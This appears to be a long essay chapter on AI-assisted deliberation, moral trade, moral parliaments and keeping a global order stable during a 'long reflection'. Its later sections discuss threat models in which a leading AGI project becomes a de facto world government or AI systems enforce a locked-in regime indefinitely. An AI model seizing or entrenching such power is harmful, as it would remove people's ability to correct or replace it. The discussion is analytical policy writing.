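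The design follows John Stuart Mill's argument that people gain from hearing an opposing view whether it is right, partly right or wrong. Even answering a wrong view helps them understand their own. Helping people learn from opposing views is a better aim for a long reflection than making their views more moderate, because it leaves open who should change their mind.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people, treat the conversation as a contest, or become more entrenched in their views. The researchers have not yet tested whether CONSIDER improves anyone's reasoning.

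### How the Habermas Machine works

Private reflection cannot produce a shared decision. In the early 2000s, American patients and doctors began to question whether the rules for allocating donated kidneys were fair. Public consultation produced a ten-factor formula that both groups praised, but the process took 20 years. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to ask whether AI could make such consultation faster without making it worse.

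Their starting point is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to one another. A session on one question took about 15 minutes.

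1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by the opinion they wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. The voting rule prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.
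5. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election favours statements that many people can accept. For example, five people might rank three drafts about votes at 16. Draft A supports the change, draft B proposes a trial in local elections, and draft C opposes the change. Two people rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but it beats each of the others by three votes to two.

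To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They gave the mediators some training and offered them a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

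Mediation also brought people's views closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change when people only read one another's opinions. However, views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, whether human or AI.

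The minority gained influence when the statements were revised. Its members made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, the majority gained supporters more often than the minority did.

In 2023 the researchers also held an online citizens' assembly, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

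| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. The evidence for the last three shifts in the table is weaker than for the first two. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that political slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts. Support rose both for easier asylum and for national pride, which usually appeal to different political camps, and this also suggests that slant was not the cause. But the participants heard no expert evidence, and the machine doesn't check facts, so they could have come to agree on something false.

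### What critics and later designers changed

Several critics object to the machine's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work things out through discussion. The machine's designers had a partial answer, which was that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and people may endorse it as a fair account without giving up their own view. But they trained the system to win endorsement, and people can easily endorse a statement that commits them to very little. In their 2026 paper, the designers acknowledge that large groups might get short, bland statements.

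Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that the choice of goal, training data and voting rule builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. The voting rule alone can change which statement wins. Suppose five people score one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and all give another a 6. The first wins 37 to 30 if the scores are added up, but the second wins if the aim is to satisfy the least happy person. An earlier version of the machine could use either rule. The 2024 version used rankings instead, partly because people can exaggerate scores.

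Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object more broadly that such tools treat political conflict as a technical problem. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, worry that participants will lose their "deliberative muscles", the abilities people need to make decisions together. They argue that citizens' assemblies build these abilities and that people maintain them only through practice. This is Vallor's concern applied to groups. A quick, private exchange with a mediator gives people little practice at listening to an opponent, though it may let shy people say what they think.

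For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest working in tiers. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results into one. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which would be much easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions.

Ten tiers would be enough to include everyone on Earth, but minority views spread across the population could be lost. A view held by one person in ten would have about one supporter at each table. If the tables' statements left out lone dissenters, the view would disappear at the first tier, even though 800 million people held it. A minority concentrated in one region would fare much better. One remedy would be to produce several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) mentions work by Fish and colleagues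 on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support, so a tenth of the population could expect about one statement in ten.

*Habermolt* deals with a different limit on scale. Even with an efficient mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. The system therefore gives users AI representatives that write and rank statements for them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* similarly considers simulating people who would never take part.

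Having AI representatives deliberate for their users could include far more people, but it removes much of the reason for including them. If Philip Kitcher is right that participants in a moral conversation have to change their own wishes in response to other people's, a representative cannot make that change for them. Users might find that "their" view had changed without knowing why. Representatives would be more useful for finding out which disagreements deserve people's limited time.

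Cities are also starting to try digital tools in real assemblies. *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026) draws lessons from the first technology-supported, multilingual assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg. Multilingual trials are particularly important for AI mediation because language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. A mediator that misunderstood some participants would give them less influence, even if its voting rule treated everyone equally.

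### From small studies to the whole world

Nobody knows whether the Habermas Machine's results would hold for global deliberation. Its participants all lived in one country and worked in groups of no more than five. The researchers measured participants' views just before and after the sessions, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted for months. Participants also had little reason to misstate their views to the mediator, since their statements decided nothing. If the future of other star systems depended on the outcome, governments and companies would pay people to write whatever opinions moved the result.

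A global mediator could also do harm through a bias too small for these studies to detect. If it moved 1 per cent of the world's 8 billion people towards one side of an evenly balanced question, it would shift 80 million people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a shift, researchers would need two groups of about 39,000 people, together nearly fourteen times as many as took part in the 2024 experiments. Using several independently built mediators would make a shared bias less likely, and comparing their results might reveal a bias.

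Most existing measures also don't distinguish better reasoning from easier agreement. People can approve of a statement, move closer together in their views and feel satisfied without learning anything. A more direct test would ask people to judge a mix of sound arguments and attractive but flawed ones, before and after using an AI assistant. The invented results below show what to look for.

| | Persuaded by sound arguments | Persuaded by flawed arguments | Difference |
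|---|---|---|---|
| Before using an assistant | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| After assistant A | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| After assistant B | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

Assistant A has made people easier to persuade, while Assistant B has made them better at telling good arguments from bad ones, even though it has changed fewer minds. A test of this difference would work best on moral arguments with factual or logical mistakes, because experts could agree on which arguments were flawed.

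Researchers could also ask people to explain an opponent's position and let the opponent judge the explanation. This could show progress that a measure of agreement would miss. For example, after a good discussion, two people might still disagree about prisons but both understand that they differ over how much punishment matters, not over whether prison reduces crime.

AI could help score large debates, but the choice of measure matters here too. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Puschmann (2026) used a language model to analyse 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. Public speakers were generally more civil and rational, while other users were rude more often but also engaged more with one another, so a score based only on politeness would have favoured the people who were less likely to reply.

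## Dividing the future among moral views that still disagree

A mediator can help people understand why they disagree, but even after careful reflection they may want very different futures. They would then have to share one, but people who value different things can often each get most of what they want.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, and he eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty for as long as Paul eats no meat. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the deal makes the world better.

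Direct opponents can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both would do better by their own standards if they gave the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Even if Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could each redirect $1,000, and he could still give his campaign $9,000.

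Sometimes no simple swap suits both sides. Suppose two people work separately on different causes, and each values the results at 10. If they worked together on one cause, the person who favoured it would value the results at 18 and the other at 8. Neither would agree to join the other's cause, but both should agree to choose the cause by tossing a coin, which gives each an average of 13. Ord also suggests side payments, such as a donation to a charity that the other person chooses.

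### Bargaining over galaxies

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will converge on the right moral view, so they think bargaining is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future. They argue that some people might find the right view and spend most of their resources on it. Even a small minority, with perhaps as little as a millionth of the world's power, could be enough if they could buy what they needed from people who cared little about it.

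A rich collector with a tiny share of the world's wealth can buy most of the Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, because most of their owners would rather have the money. Similarly, a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent negotiators to find many such deals and make them easy to arrange.

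The potential gains are largest when one group is easy to satisfy. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. A majority with 90 per cent of all resources wants a pleasant, familiar society near home. It would get 99 per cent of what it wants from the Milky Way and the last 1 per cent from the other 999 galaxies together. A minority with 10 per cent of resources values every galaxy equally. The table compares a proportional split, in which the two groups divide every galaxy 90 to 10, with a trade in which the majority takes the whole Milky Way and the minority takes the rest.

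| | Majority gets | Minority gets |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional split | 90% of its ideal | 10% of its ideal |
| Trade | 99% of its ideal | 99.9% of its ideal |
| Gain from trading | 9 points | 89.9 points |

Both groups gain, but the majority could hold out for better terms. If it kept the Milky Way and 400 other galaxies, it would get 99.4 per cent of its ideal and the minority would get 59.9 per cent of its own, which is still far more than 10 per cent.

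The result also depends on what happens if the groups make no deal. Suppose that, without one, the majority would get 900 galaxies, including the Milky Way. It would have 99.9 per cent of its ideal, and handing over the other 899 galaxies would reduce that to 99 per cent. To get them, the minority would have to offer something the majority valued more, such as resources the majority could use sooner or a promise to avoid practices it disliked.

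The gains are much smaller if both groups value every galaxy equally. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that if two such groups start with one galaxy each, trade can at best double what each gets. Even that would require a way to use both galaxies that each group considers nearly ideal. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might manage it by creating beings who are both blissful and wise. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods probably couldn't, although their views are superficially more alike.

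This seriously limits the hopeful argument, because more people may want distant galaxies once they are rich enough to have everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 were altruistic when the bargaining took place, altruists would make up about one in 100 of the people who wanted distant galaxies. Trade might then increase the altruists' share tenfold, but only from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

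### What breaks a bargain

Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. A trade leaves both people better off than if they had never met, but this threat leaves Bob worse off whether he pays or refuses. Decent people may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought's essay says that little public research exists on this problem, partly because writing about threats might make them more likely.

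A deal can also fail because one side objects to what the other does, however far away it happens. In the galaxy example, suppose the majority thinks it is wrong to create digital minds and loses 0.02 points for every galaxy the minority fills with them. Under the proportional split, the minority has the equivalent of 100 galaxies, so the majority's score falls from 90 to 88. Under the trade, the minority has 999 galaxies and the majority's score falls from 99 to about 79, so the majority would now refuse the trade. If the majority could make laws for the whole universe, it might ban digital minds, even if the minority valued them far more than the majority disliked them.

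Unequal power affects both who gets to bargain and what they can demand. If only a few people control the future, the right moral view may have no supporters among them. Rivals might therefore do better to make a deal before they know who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources, while the loser gets 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each.

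Finally, a bargain does little good if the parties can't enforce it. Ord separates two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has really stopped eating meat, for which she could ask for evidence. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which even Paul may not know. Some people might even start eating meat hoping to be paid to stop. Better monitoring, which a worldwide agreement would need in any case, could help with broken promises, but it can't directly show what someone would have done without a deal.

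### Views with and without a ceiling

The damage that threats do depends on how a moral view adds up good and bad. On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good the future could be. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives the example of total utilitarianism, on which more happy people can always make things better. On a bounded view, there is a limit, and further resources make little difference once the future is close to it.

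Suppose the future contains a million units of good, and people carry out threats that create 10,000 units of bad. If value has no ceiling and good and bad count equally, the future is worth 990,000, or 99 per cent of its value without the threats. If each unit of bad instead counts 200 times as much as a unit of good, the total is minus one million.

Suppose the view has a ceiling of 100. If the ceiling applies to the good minus the bad, the future is still worth the full 100 when good and bad have equal weight. But if the ceiling applies only to the good, the future is worth 100 minus 10,000, or minus 9,900. Adding a floor of minus 100 for the bad would bring the total up to zero. A very small share of resources can therefore ruin the future on some bounded views and barely matter on others.

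For each of the main cases, the table gives the conclusion in Forethought's essay about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future if that moral view is correct. The unbounded cases assume that value keeps rising roughly in proportion to resources.

| If the correct view is | And people carry out some threats | And nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with good and bad combined and given similar weight | Likely | Likely |
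| Bounded, with good and bad combined but bad weighing much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than nothing | Likely |
| Unbounded, with good and bad given similar weight | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Unbounded, with bad weighing much more | Unlikely | Uncertain |

Under most of these views, preventing threats would therefore be worth large sacrifices, but it wouldn't stop groups from competing for the same galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend setting aside a small share of resources for people whose views are easy to satisfy, because the others would give up very little. Such views may be less common than they seem, since Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* finds that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy.

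### The moral parliament

People can't settle everything by taking separate galaxies. They would need to decide jointly, for instance, whether anyone may create suffering digital minds, or how to use a galaxy that several groups want. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop a method that could help, although they designed it for one person unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person follows the result. A society could instead allocate delegates according to how many people support each theory.

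Newberry and Ord show how the choice of rule matters with the example of Kira choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30 per cent to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to a rule against eating pork. If she follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which has 50 per cent support. A parliament would probably choose lentil curry, which is few delegates' first choice but none strongly opposes.

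To encourage such compromises, Newberry and Ord favour a rule called proportional chances voting. An option with 20 per cent of the votes has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with small groups. The rule also gives no advantage to a theory that treats every decision as enormously important, because a theory's influence depends only on its number of delegates.

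In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Adelstein suggests that if there are no moral facts, AI should decide humanity's future as a parliament would, with delegates for the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, 50 per cent of the delegates are totalists, who want the greatest total welfare. Another 30 per cent hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people, so creating a happy person does not in itself improve the world. The other 20 per cent hold a critical-level view, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a set threshold.

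Suppose this parliament has 100 delegates who must decide how to use 1,000 galaxies. In the invented scores below, each theory gives 100 to its favourite option and 0 to its least favourite. The totalists prefer mildly happy lives because they assume these produce more total welfare from the same resources.

| Option | Totalists (50) | Person-affecting (30) | Critical-level (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
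| Mildly happy new lives everywhere | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything for people who already exist | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Very happy new lives everywhere | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Milky Way for existing people, very happy new lives elsewhere | 70 | 95 | 99 |

If delegates vote for their favourite option and the option with the most votes wins, the totalists prevail by 50 votes to 30 and 20. They have no reason to compromise, even though the result is the worst possible for everyone else.

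Under proportional chances voting, the same votes would give the totalists only a 50 per cent chance of winning. Their average score would be 64, from a half chance of 100 and a one-in-five chance of 70. The person-affecting delegates would average 30, and the critical-level delegates 35. All three groups would therefore do better by agreeing to vote for the last option in the table.

The totalists could still bargain for more, such as mildly happy lives in a fifth of the distant galaxies. That would raise their score to about 76 and cut the critical-level delegates' score to about 79. The other delegates would still prefer this to the lottery, so the outcome depends partly on who negotiates best.

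A lottery could also give an unpopular option the whole universe. Newberry and Ord avoid this by letting the imaginary delegates believe there will be a lottery, then choosing the option with the most votes. Imaginary delegates can be assumed not to know about the trick, but real politicians would soon notice it, and so might AI delegates that had read about the method. A real parliament would probably have to hold a genuine lottery or find another way to protect minorities.

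Majority votes in a parliament can also contradict each other. Suppose three equal groups of delegates rank three options in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Considering many decisions together can reduce such problems, because delegates can trade votes on questions they think are minor for votes on those they consider vital. But a single decision about the entire future would be too complicated for human delegates to work through.

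### Automated parliaments

AI delegates could negotiate much faster than people and consider many more decisions at once. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a design in which each delegate consists of three AI models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's moral theory, a modifier revises the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores every final answer from 0 to 1. The system multiplies each delegate's score by the credence in its theory, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

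In their example, twenty people stranded on a desert island must share a limited supply of food. The delegate for deontology, which bases ethics on duties and rights, first proposes equal shares. After the utilitarian and the virtue ethicist revise other answers in turn, one of the final versions gives everyone some food, puts those in need first and uses the rest to reward useful work. To stop delegates from revising answers simply to please the others, the design gives them a bonus for a winning answer only if it also scores well enough on their own theory.

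Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring stage. Its loss, a measure of error, was 57.3 per cent lower than a simpler method's on morally contentious scenarios. However, only their system had worked examples in its instructions, which may explain some or all of the improvement. The experiment doesn't show that AI delegates can find good compromises. A better test would give the delegates disputes like the one over the 1,000 galaxies, with known scores for each side, and check how often they found a deal that every side preferred to the lottery.

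One ambitious version would put the parliament inside a superintelligence. Commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), OscarD proposed that the United States and China build one together and give each country's values a share of the delegates. OscarD thinks a single agent could make moral trades more easily than two rival powers, which might threaten each other or waste resources competing for space. Another commenter replied that if the two countries could cooperate that well, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe. That reply is convincing, because a fair parliament inside an AI would be useless if the builders couldn't control the AI.

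### Markets and redistribution

Some people would leave most of these choices to markets. Under this proposal, governments would prevent monopolies, redistribute wealth, and tax activities that harm others. People would then buy the futures they wanted, without having to design an ideal society or agree on a moral theory.

Supporters appeal to two theorems in economics. According to the first, a competitive market without failures such as pollution or monopoly reaches an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. That outcome could still be terrible. If one person owned nearly everything and 8 billion people were miserable, the market might still be efficient as long as any improvement for the 8 billion made the owner worse off. According to the second theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome under certain conditions if governments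 first redistribute wealth in the right way. The result then depends largely on the redistribution, which people have to agree on before trading starts.

Governments could auction the rights to other stars, but someone with twice as much money could buy twice as many. They could instead give every citizen an equal, tradable share. Russia tried something similar in the 1990s, when it gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. To prevent a repeat, Forethought's paper on early agreements suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can sign away, perhaps to 10 per cent, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

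Markets also provide too little of what many people value slightly. Forethought's work on moral public goods, things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it with either simulations of themselves or flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as the same amount of flourishing and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switched, there would be a million galaxies of flourishing, which each person would value 1,000 times as much as the one galaxy of simulations they gave up. With only 500 people, the switch would leave everyone worse off, which is one argument for spreading power widely.

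Voluntary contracts might not bring about the switch, because each person would do best if everyone else switched and they didn't. A contract that required all million people to sign would fail if one refused. If 90 per cent were enough, most people could reasonably expect their own signature to make no difference. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people to pay for goods they have voted for. However, a majority could use taxes to fund things that others thought worthless or cruel, such as excessive punishment. A market would still need something like a parliament to decide what to tax, fund and forbid.

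## Keeping a global course stable without fixing mistakes in place

Neither a parliament nor a market can divide the future if one group seizes control of it while the others are still deliberating. Some arrangement has to keep humanity's options open until deliberation ends, possibly for a very long time. But an arrangement strong enough to hold off every rival may also be strong enough to make its own mistakes permanent.

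### What competition could decide first

In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that competition could ruin the future. One is a negative-sum race, which leaves everyone worse off than if they had all held back. For example, rival powers might burn up much of the universe's resources in a rush to settle it first. Since all of them would rather go slower, an agreement that each side can trust would solve the problem.

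Agreement doesn't help against a rival that wants to race for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that care only about growing and consuming as fast as possible, and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. In more ordinary cases, a group could win because it is willing to lie, or because it never stops to ask whether its strategy is wrong. A society in the middle of a long reflection would be at a disadvantage against such a group.

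A small growth advantage becomes large if it lasts, as with the savings of patient altruists. If a ruthless group started with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources and its holdings grew by 1 per cent a year relative to everyone else's, it would own half of all resources after about 700 years, but only 0.103 per cent after three years.

One hope is that AI assistants could compete on their owners' behalf, earning money and providing protection while the owners decide what to do with the proceeds. Carlsmith thinks this could make up for the weakness of human labour, but not for values that put the people who hold them at a competitive disadvantage. The classic answer to the problem of disadvantageous values is to restrict competition.

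### Singletons, treaties and shared limits

A singleton would be the most powerful way to restrict it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can defeat any threat to its rule and controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. So would a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice because it does little except guarantee their security. Even a moral code could count, if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everybody else had to join.

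A singleton could stop arms races and space races and prevent one country from using a technological lead to take everything. But nobody outside it could correct it. When a state adopts a ruinous policy today, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to somewhere better. Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would lack these protections, although a good one might deliberately preserve many different societies.

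Under a treaty regime, several powers stay independent but accept common rules. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of the United States and China each pledging to limit how much new power generation it builds every year. Power stations are hard to hide, and either country could respond to a breach by building more the following year. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a stricter treaty, under which both countries would design all their military and police AI to uphold the agreement and would inspect each other's systems to check. These inspections would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside an AI.

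The least restrictive option is to forbid a few acts and allow everything else. For instance, MacAskill suggests that new space laws could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, while hardly anyone in the field expects rapid expansion into space.

| Arrangement | What deters cheating | What people are free to do | Main danger |
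|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | An agency that nobody can defeat | Whatever the agency allows | Nobody outside can correct it |
| Treaty regime | Retaliation by the other powers | Anything the treaty doesn't cover | Secret cheating, or one power growing too strong to punish |
| A few shared limits | Joint enforcement of those limits | Nearly everything | Leaving a decisive step off the list |

These arrangements overlap. An unbreakable ban on leaving the solar system requires some agency or alliance that can defeat anyone who tries to leave, and such a body comes close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. His almost invisible machine differs from a dictator mainly in how little it does with its power. So the choice depends more on what else the enforcers can do, and who could stop them, than on what the arrangement is called.

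A singleton could also emerge without anybody choosing one. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider how this could happen through artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If an intelligence explosion gave the first AGI project a large enough lead, that project could become a world government in practice. They say this possibility strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies working under a temporary agreement.

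They would also fix each country's share of the votes. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. With one vote per country, people in about 100 of the smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. They recognise that fixed shares could become unfair too. If a country with a tenth of the votes grew to have nine-tenths of the coalition's people, most people would have very little say.

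### A convention before the explosion

MacAskill's proposal for a global convention, published in January 2026, would let governments choose an arrangement before events chose one for them. It has four steps:

1. Experts define in advance the point at which an intelligence explosion begins. They use measures of AI ability, investment and the wider economy as guidelines, and a panel makes the final decision.
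2. The United States promises to pause its most advanced AI development for one month when that point arrives.
3. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause as well and don't try to steal AI models.
4. The delegates draft treaties on subjects that current law barely covers, such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

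The convention is meant to take place during a brief period when politicians could see that an intelligence explosion was close and AI could help the delegates think, but no country was yet so far ahead that it could ignore threats from the others. MacAskill compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States wrote almost entirely, and he expects the United States to make the final decisions again.

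He argues that losing a month would do the United States little harm if its lead were longer than that. In return, rivals would have less reason to steal its models, cut off its supply of chip-making equipment or attack first. Political leaders might also welcome a chance to manage a change that could remove them from power. AI researchers could add pressure by agreeing to stop work if the government broke its promise.

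It would be hard to agree on when the explosion had begun. One reader of the proposal pointed out that the panel might declare an explosion when none was happening, or everyone might wait for one while dangers from gradual progress accumulated. By September 2026, Amodei was already describing AI that was getting better at building its successors, and experts could easily disagree about whether this was the start.

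A month is also too short to settle questions such as the rights of digital minds. MacAskill hopes the delegates would extend the pause if they needed to. He admits that the treaties might have little force if the United States soon held all the power anyway. He presents the plan as unfinished and doesn't intend to develop it. The convention would be most useful if it produced temporary rules and left the moral questions open.

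### Rules that expire

The idea of temporary rules is old. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation." Forethought's essay on improving the future recommends similar expiry clauses for any major new law or institution. A law might lapse after 20 years, or after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation. A deadline based on computation would suit a period in which AI systems did centuries of thinking in a year.

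Temporary terms can also help secure an agreement. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which made countries other than the United States more willing to join. Members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later.

Governments could also agree now on rules that would take effect later. For example, a limit on claiming resources in space might begin only when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Such a limit could matter a great deal. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured a large share of it could outgrow all the others without fighting a war. MacAskill says he has not examined these ideas closely and expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful.

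### How AI could make an institution last

Human institutions change partly because their founders die, their successors want different things, and officials disobey or reinterpret the rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI could overcome these causes of change by making it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals for millions of years and plausibly trillions.

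They say a feature of the world is locked in once people can be much more certain how it will turn out in the long run. The feature may still change. For example, if one country won permanent control of the world, its laws might be very different a million years later, but many other futures would have become almost impossible.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* explains how a dominant power could preserve a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and would design all its military and police machines to obey the constitution and refer disputes to that AI. It would store copies of the AI in several places so that no single accident or attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison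 and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution.

Checking copies against one another is a very effective way to correct damage. Suppose each bit in a copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong by the next inspection. With three independent copies and a majority vote, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies have the error, which happens about three times in a million. But if the original AI misunderstood the constitution, every copy would have the same misunderstanding, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

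Other causes of change could also disappear. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of his own mind. Rulers could design new beings to support the regime, or people could make their own political and religious beliefs impossible to change. New technology would no longer disrupt a society that had already invented nearly everything. If star systems were easy to defend, conquest would stop changing the balance of power.

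In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson replies that immortality does not produce stable values. Clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change greatly, and software can last indefinitely but tends to decay. These examples show that things can last without staying the same, but they are weaker evidence about an institution that could consult a perfect copy of its founder, which no city has been able to do. The larger doubt is whether anyone can give an AI the intended goals.

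A group would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this danger "lock-in escape velocity". A world government might first secure its power for ten years, then use those years to secure another 20, and those to secure 40 more. If it had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halved in each later one, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. Ord's existential security relies on the same arithmetic, because a civilisation or a tyranny can last indefinitely if the risks to it keep falling.

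### How reliable the arrangement has to be

If an arrangement has the same chance *r* of failing each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of failure each year | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 37% | 0.004% | almost never |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.97% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
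| 0.001% | 99.997% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An arrangement with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk has to be about 0.01 per cent. An institution with an even chance of surviving for 250 years, roughly the age of the United States, would have only a 6 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000.

A shorter period of reflection needs a less reliable truce, which is a strong argument for compressing it. A three-year truce has a 90 per cent chance of lasting even if the risk of collapse is 3.5 per cent a year. Politicians might achieve that with ordinary treaties and inspections. For a 1,000-year truce to have the same chance, the yearly risk would have to be more than 300 times lower, and the only known ideas for achieving this are the lock-in tools that make a permanent tyranny possible.

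### The same tools for openness and tyranny

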